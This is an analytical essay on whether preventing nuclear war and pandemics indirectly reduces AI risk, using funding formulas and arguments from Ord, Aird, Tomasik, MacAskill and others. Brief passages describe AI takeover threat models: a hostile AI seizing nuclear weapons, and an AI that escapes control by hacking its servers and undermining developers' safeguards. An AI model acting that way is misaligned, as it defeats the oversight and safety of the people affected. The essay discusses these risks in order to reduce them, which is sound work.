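# Counting nuclear and pandemic risk reduction as indirect AI safety work

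## What the argument claims and what it does not

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence argue that preventing nuclear war and pandemics is partly AI safety work, because such a disaster would leave the world in a worse position to develop AI safely. Their argument is about the AI transition, the period when AI systems match and then exceed humans at most work, which lasts until it is clear who or what controls them. AI risk is the probability that this transition ends in human extinction or in a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

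Suppose a foundation cares about AI risk above everything else, and two applications arrive that have nothing to do with AI. One group wants to run a crisis hotline between two nuclear-armed governments, so that officials can talk within minutes of a false alarm. The other wants to test wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, so that health agencies hear of an outbreak weeks sooner. The foundation could reply that both are fine projects for somebody else. The case for paying goes like this:

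1. A catastrophe could happen before events settle the outcome of the AI transition. (A catastrophe here is a nuclear war or pandemic that kills many millions but leaves survivors able to go on developing technology.)
2. Such a catastrophe would raise AI risk.
3. Money can make it less likely.
4. So that money buys some reduction in AI risk.

The indirect benefit is the reduction in line 4. The window is the years left until events settle the outcome. A war that breaks out after the window closes cannot change AI risk, however many people it kills, so a short window leaves less time for the catastrophe that premise 1 needs. There is still some reason to expect a catastrophe within a short window. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very rapid AI progress would itself raise the risk of nuclear war.

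The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* gives the common view that rival states would race to build more powerful AI and neglect safety, but a catastrophe might also make AI less dangerous. The conclusion is modest enough that a foundation could accept all four lines and still turn both applicants away, because the same dollar might do more if it went directly to AI work.

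### Existential risk and risk factors

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Existential risk is the probability of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, from any cause. Ord's wording, quoted in *A critique of The Precipice*, is "permanent destruction of humanity's potential". A permanent collapse of civilisation would qualify, but most disasters would not. The review *Extinction of the human species* distinguishes existential risks from global catastrophic risks, a looser term for events that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide, and notes that only some of those events would end in extinction. The argument concerns global catastrophes that humanity could survive.

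A war that humanity would survive can still add to existential risk if it makes another danger worse. Ord calls anything that does this a risk factor, whether or not it could cause an existential catastrophe by itself. Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, compared war between great powers to smoking, which doctors treat as a risk factor because it can kill through many diseases, including lung cancer.

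Ord explained how to measure a risk factor in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview with an organisation that gives careers advice. Imagine a button that guarantees no war between great powers for the next century. Press it and see how far total existential risk falls. That fall is the size of the factor, and for great-power war Ord guessed about a tenth of the century's total. Many factors have no natural zero (some tension between states will always remain), so the general definition uses the lowest level the factor could reach:

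size of a risk factor = existential risk with the factor at its present level − existential risk with the factor at its minimum

The result is in the same unit as for any other existential risk, so a funder can compare diplomacy with asteroid defence. Ord thought people in his own circle tended to admire someone who worked on asteroids and overlook someone easing tensions between the United States and China, although asteroids pose far less than a 1% risk per century.

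The sizes of several factors cannot be added together, however, because each is measured as if the others were still in place. If great-power war disappeared, much of the danger of nuclear war would disappear with it, so a foundation that claimed credit for the full size of both would count part of the benefit twice.

Ord also called the idea dangerous. Better education and many other things people already value probably lower existential risk a little, so almost anyone can present a favourite cause as existential risk work. He worried that effort would then shift from specific, neglected dangers to work that already has plenty of support. The foundation's two applicants have an obvious incentive to reason this way, which is a good reason to ask them how large the effect would be as well as how it would come about.

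### A formula for the indirect benefit

Ord's method, narrowed to AI, gives a formula with three terms:

**indirect benefit = r × p × s**

For the hotline, p is the probability of a nuclear catastrophe within the window, and r is the fraction of p that the grant removes compared with what would have happened without it. If the two governments were about to set up the same line themselves, r is zero. The shift, s, is AI risk if a catastrophe happens within the window minus AI risk if none does, in percentage points, so the product of the three is also in percentage points of AI risk. Wastewater testing needs its own values for all three, since a pandemic may differ from a nuclear war in how likely it is, how preventable it is, and how bad it would be for the AI transition.

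The formula follows from some short bookkeeping. Write A for AI risk if no catastrophe happens within the window. If one does happen, AI risk is A + s. Today nobody knows which world is coming, so overall AI risk is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

(1 − p) × A + p × (A + s) = A + p × s

A grant that reduces p by a fraction r lowers AI risk from A + p × s to A + (1 − r) × p × s, a reduction of r × p × s. If r were 1, the benefit would be p × s, which is also the benefit of pressing Ord's button if it abolished the catastrophe and the funder counted only AI risk.

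The algebra does not require s to be positive. If a catastrophe would make AI less dangerous, s and the indirect benefit are both negative. The hotline would then save many lives but make the AI transition slightly riskier.

The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that the grant changes only p. A hotline might build enough trust between two governments to help them agree on AI, which would lower A even if no war was ever coming. Wastewater testing often cannot stop an outbreak from starting, but it can give health agencies time to keep the outbreak small. This counts as a reduction in p only if it prevents deaths on the scale of many millions. If it makes a catastrophe milder without preventing it, it reduces s instead.

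The quantity s has to measure the effect of the catastrophe itself, with everything else about the world held fixed. Nuclear wars are more likely in worlds where the great powers already distrust each other, and AI may be more dangerous in those worlds with or without a war. Rapid AI progress could have the same effect if Cotton-Barratt is right that it makes nuclear war more likely, since it may also leave less time for safety work. Someone who simply compared worlds with and without a war would blame the war for dangers that were there before it. The distrust, for example, would remain even if the hotline prevented the war.

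Discussing climate change in the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord noted that two independent events with a probability of one in a hundred each will coincide only once in ten thousand, so scenarios that require both tend to contribute little risk. The argument about AI partly escapes this problem because it does not need a second rare accident. Developers are trying to bring about the AI transition anyway, and the question is how much worse it goes after a catastrophe. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, added that the size of a risk factor depends heavily on the size of the risk it acts on. Ord agreed, and suggested that even ordinary climate stress on governments might raise the largest risks, including AI, by something like a tenth, though he described this as only a sketch. A given proportional increase matters far more when the risk is already large, which explains why people make the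 argument about AI and seldom about asteroids.

The term s leaves out harm that reduces humanity's long-term potential without causing an existential catastrophe. A commenter on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* pointed out that a nuclear war could do such harm, for instance if slightly worse values ended up locked into AI systems. Value lock-in (the values or political order of one period becoming permanent) counts towards AI risk only if the loss is drastic. A funder who also cares about smaller losses would need to add another term for them.

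### Other reasons to fund the same work

Nuclear and pandemic work has several justifications, which people often fail to distinguish. *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* (Michael Aird, 2022) separates them for nuclear work. Aird wrote it for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and he thought many of them focused on one or two goals without noticing the rest. He drafted the list in about three hours and meant it as a starting point.

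| Label | What the nuclear work is for |
|---|---|
| 1a | Reducing fairly direct paths from nuclear weapons to lasting harm, such as a nuclear winter that kills almost everyone |
| 1b | Reducing vaguer or harder-to-foresee paths to lasting harm, including nuclear war as a risk factor |
| 2a | Giving individuals skills, credibility and contacts for later work on other topics |
| 2b | Giving the movement as a whole the same assets |
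| 2c | Producing research that is useful for other topics |
| 2d | Helping the movement to recruit and keep people |
| 2e | Correcting the movement's own mistakes about nuclear risk |
| 3 | Reducing harm to people in the near term |

The indirect benefit is only part of 1b, because a nuclear war could also worsen dangers unrelated to AI. Aird ranked 1a and 1b together at the top, but called his view "pretty unstable".

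A hotline that prevents a nuclear war saves millions of lives, which is goal 3. For most people that is reason enough to pay for the hotline, and it may well be the best reason, but the lives saved are not a reduction in AI risk, so the foundation cannot enter them in the formula. Goal 3 and reducing AI risk can also favour different projects, because near-term harm grows roughly with the number of deaths, while a small nuclear exchange might kill comparatively few people and still wreck relations between the states building the most advanced AI.

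A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might also end humanity directly, which goal 1a covers in the nuclear case. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%. The risk of direct extinction has to stay out of p and s. No AI transition can go wrong once humanity is extinct, so a war that killed everyone would count in the formula as a reduction in AI risk. The definition of a catastrophe therefore requires survivors who can go on developing technology.

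A hostile AI might seize or threaten to use nuclear weapons to take power, and people might use AI to design a pathogen. Preventing either is direct AI risk work, because the danger comes from the AI rather than from the aftermath of an earlier disaster. Aird treated the nuclear version as an unusual subtype of 1a and expected it to call for quite different measures. He thought that making political and military leaders less willing to launch would do approximately nothing against a hostile AI, but that changing the size and structure of nuclear forces so that nobody can easily detonate many weapons might help. By that reasoning, a crisis hotline has almost no value against AI takeover, even if its indirect benefit is large. Wastewater testing is harder to classify, because it would detect an AI-designed pathogen as readily as a natural one. The foundation can claim both direct and indirect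 benefits for it if it estimates them separately.

Nuclear work may also train people for AI governance and yield lessons for it (goals 2a to 2c). A researcher might study Cold War arms races and treaties and then apply what she learns to AI, or get to know national security officials whose help she later needs. *CERI SRF 22 nuclear risk stream*, a post about a summer research fellowship, recommends this route to some aspiring AI governance researchers, though not to those who could already get a job in the field. Aird took these benefits seriously but suspected that people overrate them, partly because they were already interested in nuclear risk and partly because they forget to ask whether cybersecurity or technology policy would be better training. One of his reviewers doubted that a few more nuclear reports would add much to the many already available, and thought the value more likely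 lay in having some people in the movement who knew the subject well.

Unlike the indirect benefit, the training benefit depends on neither p nor s. The researcher learns just as much even if no nuclear war was going to happen or her project does nothing to prevent one. Aird suggested that a grant made mainly for lessons about AI should perhaps count simply as AI grantmaking.

He expected his scheme to be most useful for fields other than AI and biological risk. In those two fields, he thought the goal would usually be just 1a, perhaps with some 1b. If so, the foundation should expect the wastewater group to base its case mainly on preventing pandemics that could end or permanently cripple humanity, and to present the effect on AI as an additional benefit.

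1b also affects which nuclear conflicts a funder should try to prevent. Somebody worried about extinction will concentrate on the largest exchanges, in which many high-yield warheads hit dense cities. Aird argued that under 1b, ten detonations over cities or four hundred against missile silos would matter too, since either could badly disrupt geopolitics. But he was unsure which disruption people had in mind. If they feared a breakdown in relations between great powers, the priority might be to prevent strikes on capital cities. If they feared losing the people and organisations that work on existential risk, it might be to prevent strikes on the cities where those people live. Aird wrote that he had not yet thought through the implications if they feared that nuclear conflict would trigger riskier development of AI or biological weapons.

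## The case that a catastrophe would make the AI transition worse

In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), written nine years before Aird's list, Brian Tomasik, a writer mainly concerned with reducing suffering, tried to explain how a disaster could make AI development riskier. He considered pandemics, nuclear war, financial collapse and several other disasters, but set extinction aside. In a 2008 survey he cited, the median respondent thought a nuclear war that killed more than a million people was thirty times as likely as one that killed everybody (30% against 1%). For natural pandemics, the same ratio was 1,200 to one. Tomasik reasoned that if such disasters matter to the distant future, they probably do so mainly through what the survivors go on to build.

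### From catastrophe to war to an AI race

His argument runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe makes war more likely.
2. War makes states pour money into new technology, take risks to get it first, and distrust each other.
3. States in that condition race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do) instead of building it slowly and jointly.
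4. The winner of a race builds something cruder and more dangerous than a cautious joint project would have built.

Tomasik offered little support for step 1. He wrote that all the disasters in the survey seemed likely to raise the chance of war, and that somebody should find out which ones raise it most. *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* similarly describes nuclear war as a "funnel" for many lesser risks. Step 1 is automatically true if the catastrophe is a nuclear war, but if it is a pandemic, all the later steps depend on step 1 being true.

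For step 2 he generalised from nuclear weapons programmes, most of which he traced to a war or a bitter rivalry between states.

Step 3 depends on who builds AGI. War sets governments against each other, but companies compete even in peacetime. Tomasik expected governments to build AGI or at least control it, because he doubted that a powerful military would leave such a technology in private hands. His companion paper, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), lists three ways private developers might escape government control: AI could improve too suddenly for anyone to foresee, the developers could hide, or they could move to a country that would not seize their work. If companies are still in the lead when a catastrophe strikes, step 3 requires either that governments take them over or direct them, or that fear of an enemy changes how they behave.

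Step 4 assumes that a racer can improve its odds of winning by skimping on safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had added that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either, so hostility would slow AI progress as well as make AI less safe, and he could not tell which effect would be larger. He also worried about the aims people would give the AI. Some researchers hoped for AI that would act on the considered wishes of all humanity, but a government in a cold war might refuse to count its enemies' wishes.

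Tomasik guessed that a future with an AGI race might be worse than a slow and cautious one by 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000%. These figures can't be used as values for s, the shift in AI risk, because he was estimating how bad the future would be, chiefly in terms of suffering, while s is a change in probability. The same neglect of safety could plausibly raise both, but a future twice as bad by his standard need not have twice the AI risk.

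A catastrophe would not matter here if AGI were bound to turn out the same way whatever people did. Tomasik considered two reasons this might be so. Intelligent people might converge on compromise because it leaves every side better off, and a humane culture might emerge again even after a collapse. But he argued that a society without institutions for cooperation may be unable to strike deals that a better-organised society could, however clever its people are. He put the probability that what people do now affects whether compromise prevents an AGI race at "definitely above 33%", and thought a realistic figure would be higher.

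He proposed using that probability as a multiplier. Suppose that a war would add 6 percentage points to AI risk if the outcome is contingent, and nothing if it is fixed. With a one-in-three chance that it is contingent, s is 2 points. The one-third is a guess, which he supported with examples of people who had changed the course of nuclear policy. The probability also leaves open whether a catastrophe would make the outcome better or worse.

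Tomasik had a separate argument for expecting a catastrophe to make the transition worse rather than better, under the heading "If it ain't broke, don't fix it". He wrote that contemporary politics is remarkably humane by historical standards, citing Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, a book about the long decline of violence. If present conditions are much better than history usually produces, a disaster that resets them will probably leave them worse. Tomasik compared this to rolling dice again after a good throw. The comparison suits a nuclear winter that sends civilisation back to a much earlier stage, but it is less apt for a pandemic that leaves the same governments and constitutions in place.

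Tomasik acknowledged that his argument might fail if only peaceful and open societies can sustain technological progress, because any civilisation able to build AGI would then be fairly humane by the time it did. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson hold a similar theory, that countries near the technological frontier need broadly shared political power to keep growing. Tomasik remained worried because he thought that conflict forces societies to improve their technology, while nothing comparable forces them to become democracies. He pointed to China as an advanced and successful country that had not become one.

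The argument supports preventing disasters but gives little support to preparing for their aftermath. Tomasik excluded shelters and space colonies because they keep people alive without averting the disorder that leads to a race. He made an exception for measures that also keep society stable in a disaster well short of extinction. Resilient foods, which people can produce with little or no sunlight after a nuclear war or a large eruption, would count only under that exception. They might qualify because governments that can feed their citizens have less reason to fight over food.

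Tomasik always treated the question as open. He listed several ways a disaster might help, and in 2015 he became less hopeful about part of the case. He always preferred direct work on cooperation on AGI.

### Worse values made permanent

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, raised a similar worry in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours. He suggested asking which countries a nuclear war would destroy, whereas people who care about the distant future normally ask how likely the war is to cause a nuclear winter and how likely that winter is to cause extinction. A nuclear war, he said, could wipe out most of the world's liberal democracies. If the survivors rebuilt today's level of technology, he guessed that the chance of liberal democracy being the predominant system was only about 50/50. He thought AGI was much more likely to go well if a liberal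 democracy developed it than if a dictatorship did, so the effect on the values of the civilisation that returned could plausibly be "the biggest deal" about a nuclear war.

Value lock-in could make this loss permanent. A dictatorship without AGI can fall, or soften when its leader dies, but one that controls AGI might be able to enforce its values indefinitely. If those values were bad enough, the loss would count towards AI risk.

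MacAskill's reasoning can be written as a formula. Let q be the probability that a liberal democracy is in the lead when AGI arrives, and let d be the extra AI risk, in percentage points, if a dictatorship leads instead. Then, if the war matters only through who leads,

s = (q without the war − q after the war) × d

If q would be 70% without a war and 50% after one, and a dictatorship would add 10 points of AI risk, then s is 2 points. Of these figures, only the 50% comes from MacAskill, and he offered it as a guess. The result depends heavily on the no-war figure. If democracies had only an even chance of leading even without a war, s would be zero by this route, however bad a dictatorship's AGI might be.

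Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on catastrophic risks and advanced AI, made the underlying point before MacAskill. Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay quotes a blog post in which Shulman wrote that the "trajectory change" from a setback to civilisation, possibly including a weakening of liberal values, could matter as much as extinction in the long run, or more. Shulman also thought that survivors would probably recover eventually, so his argument did not depend on a permanent collapse.

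A comment that appears to be Shulman's, under Vasco Grilo's post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, describes a quicker route. In it, AGI is already close when Russia and the NATO countries fight a nuclear war that largely destroys the NATO economies and their computer chip supply chains. This leaves China to dominate the world and the creation of AGI. The commenter thought this would make a big difference to the chance of permanent totalitarianism, with one dictator's values overriding everybody else's. The scenario requires one authoritarian power to keep its AI industry while its democratic rivals lose theirs, but it doesn't require an extreme nuclear winter or a long rebuilding period.

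Grilo challenged that condition. He replied that the United States might attack China as well, to keep its position as the leading power. He also wrote that he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war this century causing an AI lock-in were below one in a hundred million. The commenter did not consider lock-in remote if the Chinese Communist Party led the development of AGI, but agreed that journals had published little on what happens when a dictatorship develops it. Neither derived a probability of lock-in, so their disagreement mostly reflects how little anyone has studied the question. Grilo's point about targets is easier to assess, because a war that also devastated China would leave no obvious leader, and the quick route would fail.

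In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) collected and disputed later statements of the same view. In a 2025 piece quoted there, MacAskill expected a culture that had survived a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less open-minded about morality. In 2015, Nick Beckstead thought a catastrophe could stall or even reverse social progress and strengthen authoritarian states relative to open ones. Tomasik had similarly supposed that people living in hardship or fear have less energy to spend on the suffering of others.

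OscarD found these authors too confident and expected democracies to survive disproportionately well. But he conceded that even if good values would eventually return, somebody might build AGI first, which could make a temporary decline permanent. The danger is therefore greatest when the catastrophe comes shortly before AGI, or when technology recovers faster than politics. Funders could also try to reduce this danger in ways other than preventing war. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, discussed with 80,000 Hours how to improve the odds that a democratic government keeps control after a nuclear war. By MacAskill's reasoning, success would reduce s even if it didn't change p, the probability of the war.

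### Lost institutions, agreements and people

A catastrophe could also destroy any means of managing AI that existed by then, such as a treaty limiting the most dangerous systems, an agency that inspects data centres, or an informal arrangement under which rival laboratories warn each other about failures. Tomasik and the commenter under Grilo's post both expected a war to damage international cooperation. The more specific fear of losing the researchers and organisations that work on AI safety is less well supported. Aird mentioned something like it as one thing people might have in mind, but he did not argue for it, and the details here are inferences.

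In his companion paper, Tomasik listed ways to avoid an AI arms race, including stronger international institutions, better treaties, trade, and better verification (checking that the other side is keeping its promises). A nuclear war between the parties would set back all of these. Verification is perhaps the easiest to lose, since it requires states to admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites, and states that have just fought a nuclear war with each other are unlikely to do so.

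How much this matters depends on how much the agreements would have achieved. Tomasik quoted the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a technological change that it wanted and was able to make. If AI treaties are equally weak, losing them will barely raise AI risk. The effect on AI risk is largest if a war destroys a working agreement. If no such agreement exists when the war begins, the war takes away the chance of a future one, which is harder to value.

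Deaths among AI researchers would raise AI risk only if safety work lost more than development did, or took longer to recover. Safety researchers often work for the companies that build advanced AI, and in the same cities, so a nuclear strike on one of those cities would kill both safety researchers and developers. Safety work could suffer more if it depends on a few specialists whose knowledge nobody has written down, while the methods for building powerful systems are widely known. But development could also suffer more, because it requires expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and a small group of safety theorists can work without much of either.

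This mechanism applies more to nuclear war than to a pandemic. A pandemic could also kill specialists, but it would have to be extremely deadly to wipe out a research field spread over several countries. A pandemic also seems more likely to postpone meetings and inspections than to end the agreements behind them.

### Pressure to deploy AI before anyone has tested it

A government facing famine or invasion may want to use an AI system before its developers have finished testing it. This mechanism is also an inference, but a remark by Shulman supports part of it. In a separate interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that when AI becomes able to automate its own improvement, having two years instead of two months, or even six months instead of two, could make an enormous difference for some of the work of making such systems safe. At that stage, a system might hack the servers it runs on and undermine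 the developers' safeguards. Shulman was talking about the pace of AI progress, not disasters, but if a few months matter that much, an emergency that uses them up is dangerous.

The emergency would have to come late in the window, when AI systems are strong enough to escape human control. If officials rush out a weaker system, it may give bad advice or crash a power grid, but its owners can still switch it off. Testing would also have to be what is delaying deployment, because skipping tests doesn't help a government that has lost the data centre it needs to run the model.

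Pressure to deploy AI early after a catastrophe would add much to AI risk only if the system officials wanted was a dangerous one. After a nuclear exchange, they might want AI to watch for the next attack, choose targets or direct weapons faster than humans can, and an error in any of those tasks could be hard to reverse. In a pandemic, they would want vaccines, drugs and forecasts of hospital demand. If a narrow program could supply these, using it early would add little to AI risk. But if only the most capable general system could, officials might press its developer to release it months ahead of schedule, and the developer might struggle to withdraw it once hospitals depended on it.

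### Why pandemics need separate treatment

Nuclear weapons destroy equipment as well as people. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, casualties would keep growing after a war between the United States and Russia as people lived with fallout and without life-sustaining infrastructure. Chip factories and data centres would be destroyed or would lack the power and parts to operate. Jeffrey Ladish, in *One Hundred Opinions on Nuclear War*, expected civilisation to recover, though not necessarily quickly. AI development would probably slow down or stop in the countries that were hit.

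A pandemic would not destroy buildings or equipment, so AI companies could keep working through one while governments had little time to watch them. The officials who would have negotiated an AI agreement or read a company's safety report would be dealing with hospitals, borders and unemployment. This is an inference, and none of Tomasik, MacAskill or Shulman makes the argument in the works discussed here. It also assumes that governments were doing something useful about AI before the pandemic.

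Distraction is a danger mainly when a pandemic is serious enough to occupy governments for years but mild enough to keep the electricity on. 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, a collection of expert interviews, includes Kevin Esvelt on human-caused pandemics that could bring down civilisation. In a pandemic that bad, the workers who run power stations and deliver supplies would die or stay at home, and undamaged data centres would lose power.

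MacAskill's worry about values does not easily apply to pandemics either. A nuclear war between particular states could eliminate particular political systems, but there is no comparable reason to expect a worldwide pandemic to spare dictatorships. Leaders might use emergency powers to weaken democracy and still hold those powers when AGI arrived, but this argument needs a claim about how governments behave in epidemics, which MacAskill's remark about nuclear war does not include.

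A pandemic could also create hostility between AI rivals if people suspect that somebody released the pathogen deliberately. Suppose an engineered virus kills millions, and American officials believe it came from a Chinese weapons programme, or Chinese officials believe it came from an American one. Both countries would feel the fear and anger that follow an attack, and both would still have their chip factories, data centres and engineers. On Tomasik's argument, this may be worse than a nuclear war, which creates hostility but also destroys much of what an AI race would require. The scenario is again an inference. It requires suspicion, correct or not, to fall on a rival in AI and to last long enough to affect decisions about AI. If investigators quickly traced the release to a small terrorist group, the two governments would have much less reason to blame each other.

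The foundation considering wastewater testing should therefore choose a value of s that depends on the kind of pandemic. A natural outbreak would cause distraction and perhaps some pressure to deploy AI early. An outbreak that one power blames on another would also cause hostility, so preventing it would probably do more for AI safety than preventing a natural outbreak with the same death toll.

### From a damaged world to a careless developer

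Apart from value lock-in, all these mechanisms work only if somebody at an AI project tests less, shares less or releases a system too soon. This is the weakest step in the case. A nuclear war would very plausibly leave the world poorer, angrier and worse governed, but it takes a further argument to show that it would also make AI developers less careful.

Tomasik's most direct evidence is a quotation from the philosopher David Chalmers about a discussion he had with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They discussed whether the American military might try to prevent advanced AI because of its dangers. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first, which they considered the greater danger. Step 4 depends on this attitude, but the evidence is thin. The discussion was informal and concerned whether to build AI at all,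 and people can insist on building something while taking great care over how they build it.

The story also suggests a limit to how much AI risk a catastrophe could add, because the people at West Point reasoned this way without a nuclear war. If the leading developers would race and cut corners in a peaceful world too, much of the danger is already part of A, the AI risk without a catastrophe, and does not count towards s. To add to s, a war would have to make an existing race more reckless. That is possible, but it is a smaller change than the one Tomasik had in mind, from a cautious joint project to a race.

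A nuclear war might also end the race to AGI, which requires at least two states that can still build it and that fear each other. In the scenario under Grilo's post, only China can still build AGI, and with no rival its government could test its systems for years. The danger would then come from its rulers' aims rather than haste. A race and lock-in by a single power largely exclude each other, so a funder who counted the full effect of both would overstate the harm.

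Finally, the argument works only if a state made reckless by war can still develop AI. A state that has lost its chip factories may be as frightened and hostile as Tomasik supposed but unable to compete in building AI. Either the war must make the state reckless without destroying its AI industry, or the recklessness must last until that industry is rebuilt. Tomasik thought that wars usually lead to more wars, because each side remembers the other as the aggressor. That is some reason to expect the hostility to last, but it does not show that the engineers who eventually build AGI would skip safety tests.

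## The case that the effect could run either way

A nuclear war that destroyed chip factories and power stations would delay advanced AI, and many people who fear AI would like it to arrive later. Any catastrophe could also leave governments and investors too poor to pay for AI research. If people used the extra years to learn how to build AI safely, the shift in AI risk (s) would be negative. This possible delay is the main source of sign uncertainty, the doubt about whether s is positive or negative.

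### An early version of the delay argument

In 2011, users of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, argued about delay under a fundraising announcement by the Singularity Institute (2011), an AI safety organisation. One commenter thought that a nuclear war was very unlikely to cause immediate extinction but might leave civilisation too damaged ever to get a good outcome from advanced AI. The commenter also thought that people in an unstable society would probably take fewer precautions with new technology, and guessed that the possibility of nuclear war lowered the chance of a good outcome by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

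Another user broke that guess into parts. If the chance of a nuclear war was one in five, and the chance of a good outcome without one was one in four, the guess implied that a war would reduce the chance of a good outcome by 2% to 20% of its value. That would make s in the formula 0.5 to 5 percentage points, although some of that would come from a failure to recover and not from AI. The user thought there was a substantial probability that the true figure was negative.

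A third commenter was unhappy to say so, but suspected that a nuclear war, or any other catastrophe short of extinction, would reduce existential risk overall because people would have more time to think about the dangers while they rebuilt.

The first commenter disagreed for two reasons. Thinking in detail about a technology may be close to useless before anyone has a credible plan for building it, because it could take so many forms. People would also think less clearly after a nuclear war, and the commenter expected this loss to be substantially greater than the gain in time. Neither side offered evidence. The first reason has weakened since 2011, because researchers can now experiment on powerful AI systems instead of guessing what they will look like. A delay today might therefore be more useful than one in 2011, but only if researchers still had those systems to work on.

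The user who broke down the guess also doubted whether people could judge the question fairly. The number of reasons someone finds on each side may depend mostly on where they looked. Nuclear war would kill so many people that almost everyone wants it to be bad for existential risk too, and anyone who tries to correct for that wish can easily overcorrect.

Tomasik included "more time for reflection" among the possible benefits of a disaster in his 2013 Center on Long-Term Risk essay, but he thought a slower economy could both help and hurt. Growth pays for people to study these questions, improves their ability to monitor new technology, and tends to reduce hostility between groups. He called it "very unclear" whether the net effect was good or bad.

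### When a delay would lower AI risk

For the delay argument to succeed, four things have to be true:

1. Slower AI is safer.
2. Safety work survives the catastrophe better than the work of making AI more capable.
3. Surviving hardware and stored knowledge do not let developers catch up quickly.
4. The gain from the delay is larger than the harm from hostility after the catastrophe.

The first condition is plausible but disputed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) wrote that the first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research should be "a strong 'probably'". She also collected arguments that speed might be safer. Fast progress now might make later progress smoother, or force it to be slower. Safety work may also be most productive just before someone builds a dangerous system, so the best plan would be to get as close as possible to that point and then stop.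 If this last argument is right, the timing of a delay matters more than its length, and a catastrophe that held AI back for twenty years at an early stage might not lengthen the last few months before the first dangerous system.

A little arithmetic shows why the second condition matters. Suppose that AI developers have T years of work left at their present pace. A catastrophe cuts their pace to a fraction c of what it was, and cuts the pace of safety work to a fraction f. Advanced AI now takes T ÷ c years to arrive, and in that time safety researchers do

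f × T ÷ c

years' worth of work at the old pace. Without the catastrophe they would have done T years' worth, so they come out ahead only if f is greater than c. Take T as 10 and c as a quarter, so that AI arrives after 40 years. If safety work continues at half its old pace, researchers do 20 years' worth, twice what they would have managed in peacetime. If it continues at an eighth, they do only 5, and the world reaches advanced AI less prepared despite a delay of 30 years.

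A commenter on *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a proposal to protect alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), gave one reason to expect f to be greater than c. The commenter argued that building AI requires much more capital than alignment research does, so a loss of capital would reduce AI development more. A much smaller population would probably also have fewer AI projects and less pressure to race. The commenter was so pessimistic about AI that a shock that halted economic progress for some decades seemed to be one of the few remaining ways to survive it.

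The claim about capital is most convincing for theoretical research, which people can do on paper. Experiments on advanced AI systems require the same chips and electricity that developers need. A poor society may also have little food to spare for theorists. The proposal partly addresses these problems. It calls for storing alignment research on durable materials such as paper, which can last more than 500 years in good conditions, and for setting up havens where researchers could continue to work. Each haven would need farming or fishing that produced a surplus, a list of researchers to evacuate, and rules to stop too many people from joining. When the proposal was written, the havens still needed a founder and a major funder. Without such preparations, f could fall a lot.

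Stored knowledge also creates a problem for the third condition. A library that preserves safety knowledge probably also preserves the methods for building powerful AI, and developers with a working design can rebuild much faster than the original inventors could. Surviving chips would help them further. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists a "hardware overhang" among the factors to consider when judging a delay. This is a stock of computing power that existing AI software does not fully use, so progress can jump once the software improves. A pandemic would leave almost all hardware intact, and a nuclear war would leave the hardware in countries that were not attacked.

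A quick recovery in AI development can reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose developers work at a quarter of their old pace for five years and then return to full speed, while safety work stays at half its old pace throughout. AI arrives after about 14 years instead of 40, and researchers have done about 7 years' worth of safety work, less than the 10 they would have done without a catastrophe. If safety work also returned to full speed after five years, the total would be slightly more than 11. The catastrophe helps only if the damage to AI development lasts, or if safety work recovers at least as well.

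The fourth condition requires weighing the gain against all the harms in the previous section, including an AI race between hostile states. Tomasik thought a new cold war would probably make AGI arrive sooner, in which case there might be no delay to offset the hostility. The commenter under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* adds that a war that wrecked the nuclear powers might lead to the release of other weapons, such as bioweapons, while disrupting the defences against them. They think most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, through damage to cooperation, liberal institutions and protection against other threats.

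All four conditions concern AI risk alone. A delay can reduce AI risk and still increase total existential risk, because advanced AI that went well might protect humanity from other dangers, including future technologies such as synthetic biology. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, delay tends to reduce total existential risk if AI risk is high compared with all other risks combined, and tends to increase it if AI risk is comparatively low. Suppose a ten-year delay lowers AI risk by 2 points, while other dangers add 0.1 points of existential risk in each extra year. Total risk then falls by 1 point. If the other dangers add 0.3 points a year, total risk rises by 1 point, although s is still negative. The extra years also lengthen the window, which leaves time for a second catastrophe whose effects might be less favorable than the first's.

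### An agreed slowdown and a destructive one

Most of the ways to slow AI that Grace discussed are choices people could make together. For example, AI companies could agree in advance on when to pause a line of research, and governments could regulate the production and trade of computing hardware. Supporting such measures doesn't commit someone to thinking that a catastrophe would help, even though it would also slow AI. That conclusion requires the second, third and fourth conditions as well as the first, and an agreement can meet those three much more easily than a war can.

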